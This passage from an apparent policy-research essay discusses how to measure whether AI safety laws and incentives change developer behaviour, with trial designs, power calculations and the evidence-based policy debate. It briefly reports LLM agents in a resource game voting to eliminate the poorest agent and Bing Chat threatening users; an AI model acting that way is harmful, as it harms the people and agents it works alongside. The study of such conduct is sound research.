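In this example, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 lowers safety. A minimum below 1.5 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by investing. If the regulator also requires the developer to reach 1, safety returns to 2. The example assumes a fixed split of the revenue, whereas in the full model the companies bargain over the split after they learn the rule. Laufer and colleagues find that the effect occurs in a wide range of cases.

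This theory is only a hypothesis about how real companies behave. It may not hold, because a developer that neglected safety could lose customers the rule does not cover, and one country's rule might affect too little of the developer's revenue to change its behaviour. Researchers could test two of the theory's predictions. After such a rule takes effect, the developer's model, tested before anyone adapts it, should be less safe than it was, and the safety of finished products should cluster just above the legal minimum. An evaluator who tested only the worst finished products might see them improve and miss that the rest had become less safe.

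The EU is a poor place for this test because it imposed duties on developers first and has postponed most duties for high-risk uses to 2027 and 2028. A better case would be a country that regulates only the companies that adapt models, in a sector large enough for developers to care about.

### The most credible design available

For the laws already in force, the best opportunity is probably to compare practices as well as companies. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, for example, but not to disclose how much energy they use for training. An evaluator could list items of both kinds in advance and look for them in archived documents from before July 2025, when the planned duties became public, and from June 2026, before the incidents. Scorers who do not know the date of a document would decide whether it contains each item. With invented figures:

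| Share of items disclosed | Early 2025 | June 2026 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers, required items | 50% | 75% | +25 |
| Large developers, other items | 40% | 50% | +10 |
| Smaller developers, the items required of large ones | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| Smaller developers, other items | 20% | 25% | +5 |

Disclosure of the required items rose by 15 points more than that of the others at large developers, and by 5 points more at smaller ones. The estimated effect is

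(25 − 10) − (10 − 5) = 10 percentage points.

Subtracting within each group removes the effect of anything that makes its members more open in general, such as pressure from investors. Subtracting the smaller developers' figure then removes the effect of anything that makes the whole industry more open about safety. The AI Act's duties began in the same period, so for items that both laws require, the estimate is the two laws' joint effect. The small number of companies still limits the estimate's precision.

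This design measures what developers disclose, because archives preserve documents better than evidence of conduct. The evaluator could also test old and new models directly where the old ones still run.

The weakest assumption is that, without the laws, disclosure of the required items would have increased relative to other items by the same amount at large and smaller developers. Lawmakers chose large developers and these items because they thought the danger was growing there. A company whose newest model can break into computer systems has its own reasons to publish a fuller safety framework, while a smaller company with a weaker model does not. The evaluator can check whether the gap between required and other items was already widening at different rates in the two groups in 2023 and 2024, but not whether that pattern would have continued without the laws as models became more capable.

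## Trials of AI safety interventions

Random assignment would remove the need for that assumption, because a lottery's result does not depend on how dangerous a company's newest model is. Nobody can assign the AI Act or SB 53 by lottery, and there are too few frontier developers to learn much from randomising between them. But trials could randomise product teams, releases or reported flaws within each developer, since these are far more numerous.

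### What a lottery could decide

At least four kinds of safety incentive would suit a trial:

| Drawn by lottery | Unit | Outcome measure | Likely spillover | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which releases get an outside audit | Release | Serious flaws that independent testers find after release | The team takes more care over its other releases | Developer, auditor |
| When outside evaluators start work | Product team | Safety steps completed before release, according to system logs | Waiting teams prepare early | Developer's board, evaluators |
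| Higher rewards for some classes of flaw | Class of flaw | Valid reports, graded by reviewers who don't know the reward | Bug hunters neglect the other classes | Developer's security staff |
| Bonuses or stricter review rules | Product team | Successful attacks by hired testers | Engineers talk to other teams or move between them | Managers, and in some countries the works council |

To measure whether audits deter careless work, an evaluator has to vary the chance of an audit from team to team. A team that knows auditors will pick one release in ten, but not which one, has the same reason to be careful with all ten. Comparing audited with unaudited releases would therefore show only what the auditors themselves corrected.

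Start dates are easier to randomise. The embedded evaluators that OpenAI has said it will allow are unlikely to be able to join every team on the same day. If a lottery sets the order in which teams receive evaluators, the teams still waiting form the comparison group.

A company could randomly choose which classes of flaw earn higher bug bounties. This would avoid relying on a single start date, as the Google study had to, but the comparison would be misleading if bug hunters shifted their effort between classes. If two classes bring in 50 reports each and the company doubles the reward for one, bug hunters might move 10 reports' worth of effort to it from the other. The classes would then bring in 60 and 40 reports, an apparent gain of 20, although the total would still be 100. The company could instead offer higher rewards to randomly chosen bug hunters, but someone with a low offer might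 pass a find to a friend with a high one.

A company could assign bonuses and review rules to whole teams, much as the student experiment on secure code gave everyone in a course section the same bonus. With dozens of teams, it could draw lots to decide which ones get a bonus or a review rule, such as requiring an engineer from another team to approve every release.

All these trials need the developer's consent, and the developers that consent may be the more careful ones. The lottery would still give a fair estimate of the effect on them, but the effect could be quite different at a developer that refused. A regulator with the necessary powers could avoid this problem by making participation compulsory.

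### Experiments so far

No frontier developer appears to have published a trial of this kind. The closest experiments study managers at other companies, or AI models.

*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) tested how American managers respond to information about AI regulation. The team's preliminary slides, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2020), describe an August 2019 survey of 1,245 managers in health care, transport or retail, at firms with at least 50 employees. Each manager read a randomly chosen short text about AI in business. One version did not mention regulation. Each of the others added information about a proposed federal law on algorithms, the plans of the industry's own regulator, existing law such as liability for negligence, or California's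 new privacy law. About 250 managers read each version, then said in how many business processes they would adopt AI in the following year and how important they considered various ethical issues.

| Text about | Change in planned uses of AI | Change in importance of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal law | −0.55 (0.26) | +0.24 (0.09) |
| Industry regulator | −0.39 (0.25) | +0.30 (0.10) |
| Existing law | −0.62 (0.25) | +0.25 (0.10) |
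| Privacy law | −0.44 (0.20) | +0.19 (0.10) |

Standard errors are in brackets, and the last column uses a scale on which unexplained differences between managers have a standard deviation of 1. The published figures may differ somewhat. The researchers' own summary, Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, gives an average of 3.4 planned uses, so the texts reduced the number of planned uses by roughly 11% to 18%. The result on safety is more consistent than the one on adoption, since all four texts significantly raised the importance of safety. None significantly raised the importance of layoffs. The regulator's text had no significant effect on adoption, and the privacy text's effect becomes significant only after statistical adjustments.

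The text without information about regulation told managers to think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy, so the experiment probably understates how much that information raises concern about these issues. The text on the federal law said the law was expected to take effect in 2020, but lawmakers were still debating a later version in 2022, according to Brookings. A more accurate text might have changed managers' plans less.

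The random assignment shows that reading a paragraph about regulation changed what managers said a few minutes later. Brookings says this measures what managers intended to do, not what they did. The managers also mostly worked for firms that use AI rather than train it. A hospital executive can respond to a new rule by buying less AI, but a company whose whole business is AI can't easily cut back on it, and it also has lawyers and engineers who can look for cheaper ways to comply.

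Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, did observe behaviour, but the subjects were AI models. Three copies of a model played a game in which they held 12 units of resources between them and had up to three rounds to pay enough into a common fund. If the fund was still short after the last round, all three were out. The experiment varied only the rule for what happened when an earlier round fell short, which is a kind of penalty for collective failure. Chen ran five rules in 228 combinations of resources and targets, with seven different models, for a total of 33,924 games. These are the average shares of agents eliminated for three of the models:

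| Who goes out when the group falls short | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the last round | 41% | 23% | 0% |
| One agent at random | 16% | 40% | 21% |
| One agent, by vote | 18% | 76% | 47% |
| The poorest agent | 48% | 71% | 46% |
| The richest agent | 9% | 37% | 58% |

Because the models, the task and the rest of the instructions stayed the same, the rule must have caused the differences. The gap between the best and worst rule ranged from 22 to 58 percentage points across the seven models. No rule was best for all of them. Penalising the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5, so a penalty that works well with one model may need retesting after an upgrade.

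Penalising the poorest agent by eliminating it gives the others an incentive to sacrifice it. Suppose three agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. If nobody contributes in the first round, the poorest agent is eliminated, and the other two still have enough units to reach the target, with 11 between them. Chen tested GPT-5.1 with instructions that no longer said who would be eliminated. In one-round games, an agent with the fewest units was eliminated 22% of the time, compared with 81% when the instructions specified who would be eliminated.

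Chen attributes this to naming the victim, since the payoffs were identical. But an agent that doesn't know who the victim will be can't plan to sacrifice anyone, so the difference may be due more to that missing information than to the naming itself. Two other results fit this reading. Plainer wording with the same information made almost no difference (84% against 87% in three-round games). And when agents played three rounds without being told the rule, many worked it out from the first elimination, and the rate rose to 65%.

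The experiment provides evidence about groups of AI agents that share a task, although the game is very simple and newer models may play differently. It provides little evidence about developers, because a company facing a penalty must weigh its costs, its reputation and the risk of a lawsuit, and the game included nothing comparable.

Two other studies come closer to developers' situation but have the same limitation. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people chose each round between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but carried a risk. Players who were ahead tended to choose the unsafe option less often, while those who fell behind kept choosing it. But players were not randomly assigned to lead or lag, since their positions depended partly on their own earlier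 choices. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), language models played the parts of AI companies, investors and a regulator. Keeping test questions secret brought most test scores closer to what customers experienced but widened the gap for a few. Dave and colleagues treat such results as hypotheses to test on real companies.

### A worked example: unannounced checks

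Suppose five developers agree to let an independent body check, without warning, whether their releases follow their published safety frameworks. Between them they have 80 product teams. Once the scheme covers a team, the body can inspect any of its releases, and it publishes every failure.

The hypothesis is that the threat of a check raises the share of releases that complete every required safety step from 60% to 80%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends setting out in advance how an intervention should produce its effect. Here, a team is expected to hear about the checks, anticipate embarrassment if a failure is published, and complete steps it would otherwise skip. If the trial finds no effect, a short survey can show whether the teams had heard of the checks.

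A lottery within each developer assigns half the teams to start in January and half to start in July. The trial compares the two groups from January to June. Drawing lots within each developer gives both groups the same mix of companies.

At the end of June, a separate group of researchers measures the outcome by examining the releases of all 80 teams, because the inspectors have no findings for the waiting teams. The researchers use system logs that show when each safety test ran. They don't know when a team started, and their findings have no consequences for the team.

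The researchers score every release against the safety framework in force on the day of the lottery. Otherwise a developer could improve its score by deleting the steps it tends to miss. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, suggests that this is a practical concern. The researchers also have to define a release in advance, for example as any change to a model or its safeguards that reaches outside users. Otherwise a team could call a risky release a minor update, or postpone it until the trial is over. The researchers should count the releases in each group to see whether this happened.

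The intention-to-treat effect is the compliance rate among teams assigned to January minus the rate among teams assigned to July, whether or not the inspectors ever gained access. If the rates are 78% and 62%, the effect of being assigned to January is 16 percentage points. If the scheme started in January for 80% of the January teams and none of the July teams, the effect on the teams it reached is 16 / 0.8 = 20 points.

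**Sample size.** With p₀ = 0.6 and p₁ = 0.8, the number of unrelated releases needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)² = 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04 ≈ 78,

where 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5% and 0.84 to a power of 80%. But releases by the same team tend to resemble each other. Assuming four releases per team in six months and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the number grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, to 149 releases. That is 38 teams per group, or 76 in total, so 80 teams leave a small reserve.

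| Correlation between a team's releases | Teams needed to detect a rise from 60% to 80% | Teams needed to detect a rise from 60% to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52 | 230 |
| 0.3 | 76 | 336 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 442 |

The developers should examine old logs before anyone settles the size of the trial, because the logs would give better values than these assumptions. The table shows that a trial of this size can't detect a modest improvement. A trial at a single developer with 20 teams would be much less sensitive, and could reliably detect only a rise from 60% to about 93%.

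**Spillover.** Teams at the same company often share safety staff. If those staff spend the spring helping the January teams, the waiting teams get less help and the checks look more effective than they are. If the staff pass on what they learn to the waiting teams, the checks look less effective than they are. By chance, some waiting teams will share staff with many January teams and others with few. The researchers can compare these two groups, after adjusting for the number of such January teams each waiting team could expect, as in the study of inspections at sister workplaces. With only 40 waiting teams, this comparison would detect only a large spillover. It would also miss any improvement that all the waiting teams made because they knew their turn was coming. Comparing the waiting teams with their own logs from the previous year gives a rough estimate of that improvement, though other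 things may also have changed.

**Failure.** With 80 teams and these assumptions, the 95% confidence interval extends about 13.5 points on either side of the estimate. The plan could call the checks a failure if the interval excludes the hoped-for 20 points, which means an estimate below 6.5. Checks that do nothing would fail this test about 80% of the time, and checks that achieve the full 20 points would fail about 2.5% of the time. An estimate above 13.5 would be significant evidence that the checks work, and one between 6.5 and 13.5 would be inconclusive.

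The plan should also count it as a failure if compliance rises but hired testers can break the new releases as easily as before. In that case, the checks have changed procedures without making the products safer, and the framework may require the wrong steps.

The guidelines also ask researchers to disclose all support from AI companies, including free access to models. This trial depends on such support, because only the developers have the logs. The agreement should therefore not let the developers veto publication.

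### Withholding a safeguard

The trial leaves 40 teams without a safeguard for six months. If the checks work as hoped, then in about 32 of their 160 releases these teams will skip a required step that the checks would have made them complete. Much of the risk falls on users and bystanders who, unlike the patients in a medical trial, have not been asked to accept it.

The best defence of the lottery is that every team eventually joins the scheme, and the lottery decides only the order. If inspectors can cover only 40 of the 80 teams in the first half of the year, the other 40 have to wait whether or not anyone studies them, as with OSHA's inspection lottery. If inspectors can cover all 80, the delay serves only the research and is much harder to defend.

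A random order can delay the most urgent checks when somebody already knows where the danger is, as the pollution inspectors in Gujarat partly did. The developers could start checking their most dangerous teams immediately and randomize the order for the rest. The result would then not cover the most dangerous teams, but that is a smaller loss than leaving them unchecked.

Some safeguards, such as the security around a model's weights and tests of whether the model helps with biological weapons, should never be removed for a trial. Evaluators can instead keep these protections for everyone and randomise an extra one, such as a second review. Researchers who find a serious danger in the logs must report it at once, even though this slightly changes the comparison group.

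Making the teams wait longer would add little. With eight releases per team instead of four, the trial would still need 62 teams rather than 76, because each further release by the same team adds less information. However, a short wait leaves no untreated group after July, so the trial can't show whether the effect lasts. The body could then use a second lottery to pick half the teams and check them twice as often as the others, to learn whether more frequent checks have a larger effect.

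### Whether to wait for evidence

Even a short trial takes months to negotiate, and models change quickly in the meantime. Researchers disagree about how much lawmakers should know before they act.

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) during the dispute over SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed. They argue that "highly committal" policy requires strong evidence of the risks it addresses, because a law based on a poor understanding of those risks may do more harm than good. They want research on marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as search engines. They also propose a blueprint that sets out in advance how to respond to possible findings. For example, people who disagree about whether AI will make large cyberattacks easier could still agree on what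 to do if it does.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the existing evidence is biased, so waiting for more of it favours some risks over others. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure, and there is no evidence of an unprecedented disaster until it happens, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded after nine successful missions.

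Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind and a nutrition label is the second. They accept that poor understanding can be a reason to delay a ban, but they think it makes rules that produce information more urgent. They list 15 goals for such rules, including the registration of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine, and the United States and the United Kingdom one each.

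They also accuse the other side of a conflict of interest. Five of the 17 signatories of *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, including a vice president at Meta and several company founders, had ties to companies that the paper did not list. The paper later added a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to read the argument critically, but they do not show that it is wrong.

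The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also want more transparency and reports of harm, and say that a registry of capable models might help. But they mostly present these as subjects for research, and Casper and colleagues object that their milestones are so vague that existing work arguably meets some of them. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether governments should require disclosure before they understand the risks well.

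A cheap reporting duty requires much less evidence than an expensive ban. If a rule costs C and prevents harm worth B when it works, it is worth adopting when the probability that it works exceeds C / B. If B is 10, a rule that costs 8 needs a probability of more than 80%, while one that costs 1 needs more than 10%. A reporting duty also produces information, and counting the value of that information would lower its threshold further.

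Casper and colleagues expect critics to say that their 15 goals would burden developers, and answer that the largest developers have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. They also expect critics to fear that disclosure would lead to stricter rules, and answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers. Both answers are reasonable, but compulsory documents can be false, as many of Gujarat's pollution audits were. A reporting duty produces evidence only if somebody independent checks the reports, and the trial above would test that claim.

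A trial of incentives can show whether a rule changes what developers do, which lawmakers need to know even when they are sure of the danger. It can't show whether the danger exists, which is the subject of much of the dispute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a broad view of evidence that includes simulations, adversarial tests and historical cases as well as observed harm. It also warns that early choices are hard to undo. For anyone who wants to run trials later, the most urgent choice is to require developers to keep their release logs and let outsiders read them, because nobody can reconstruct a baseline without them.
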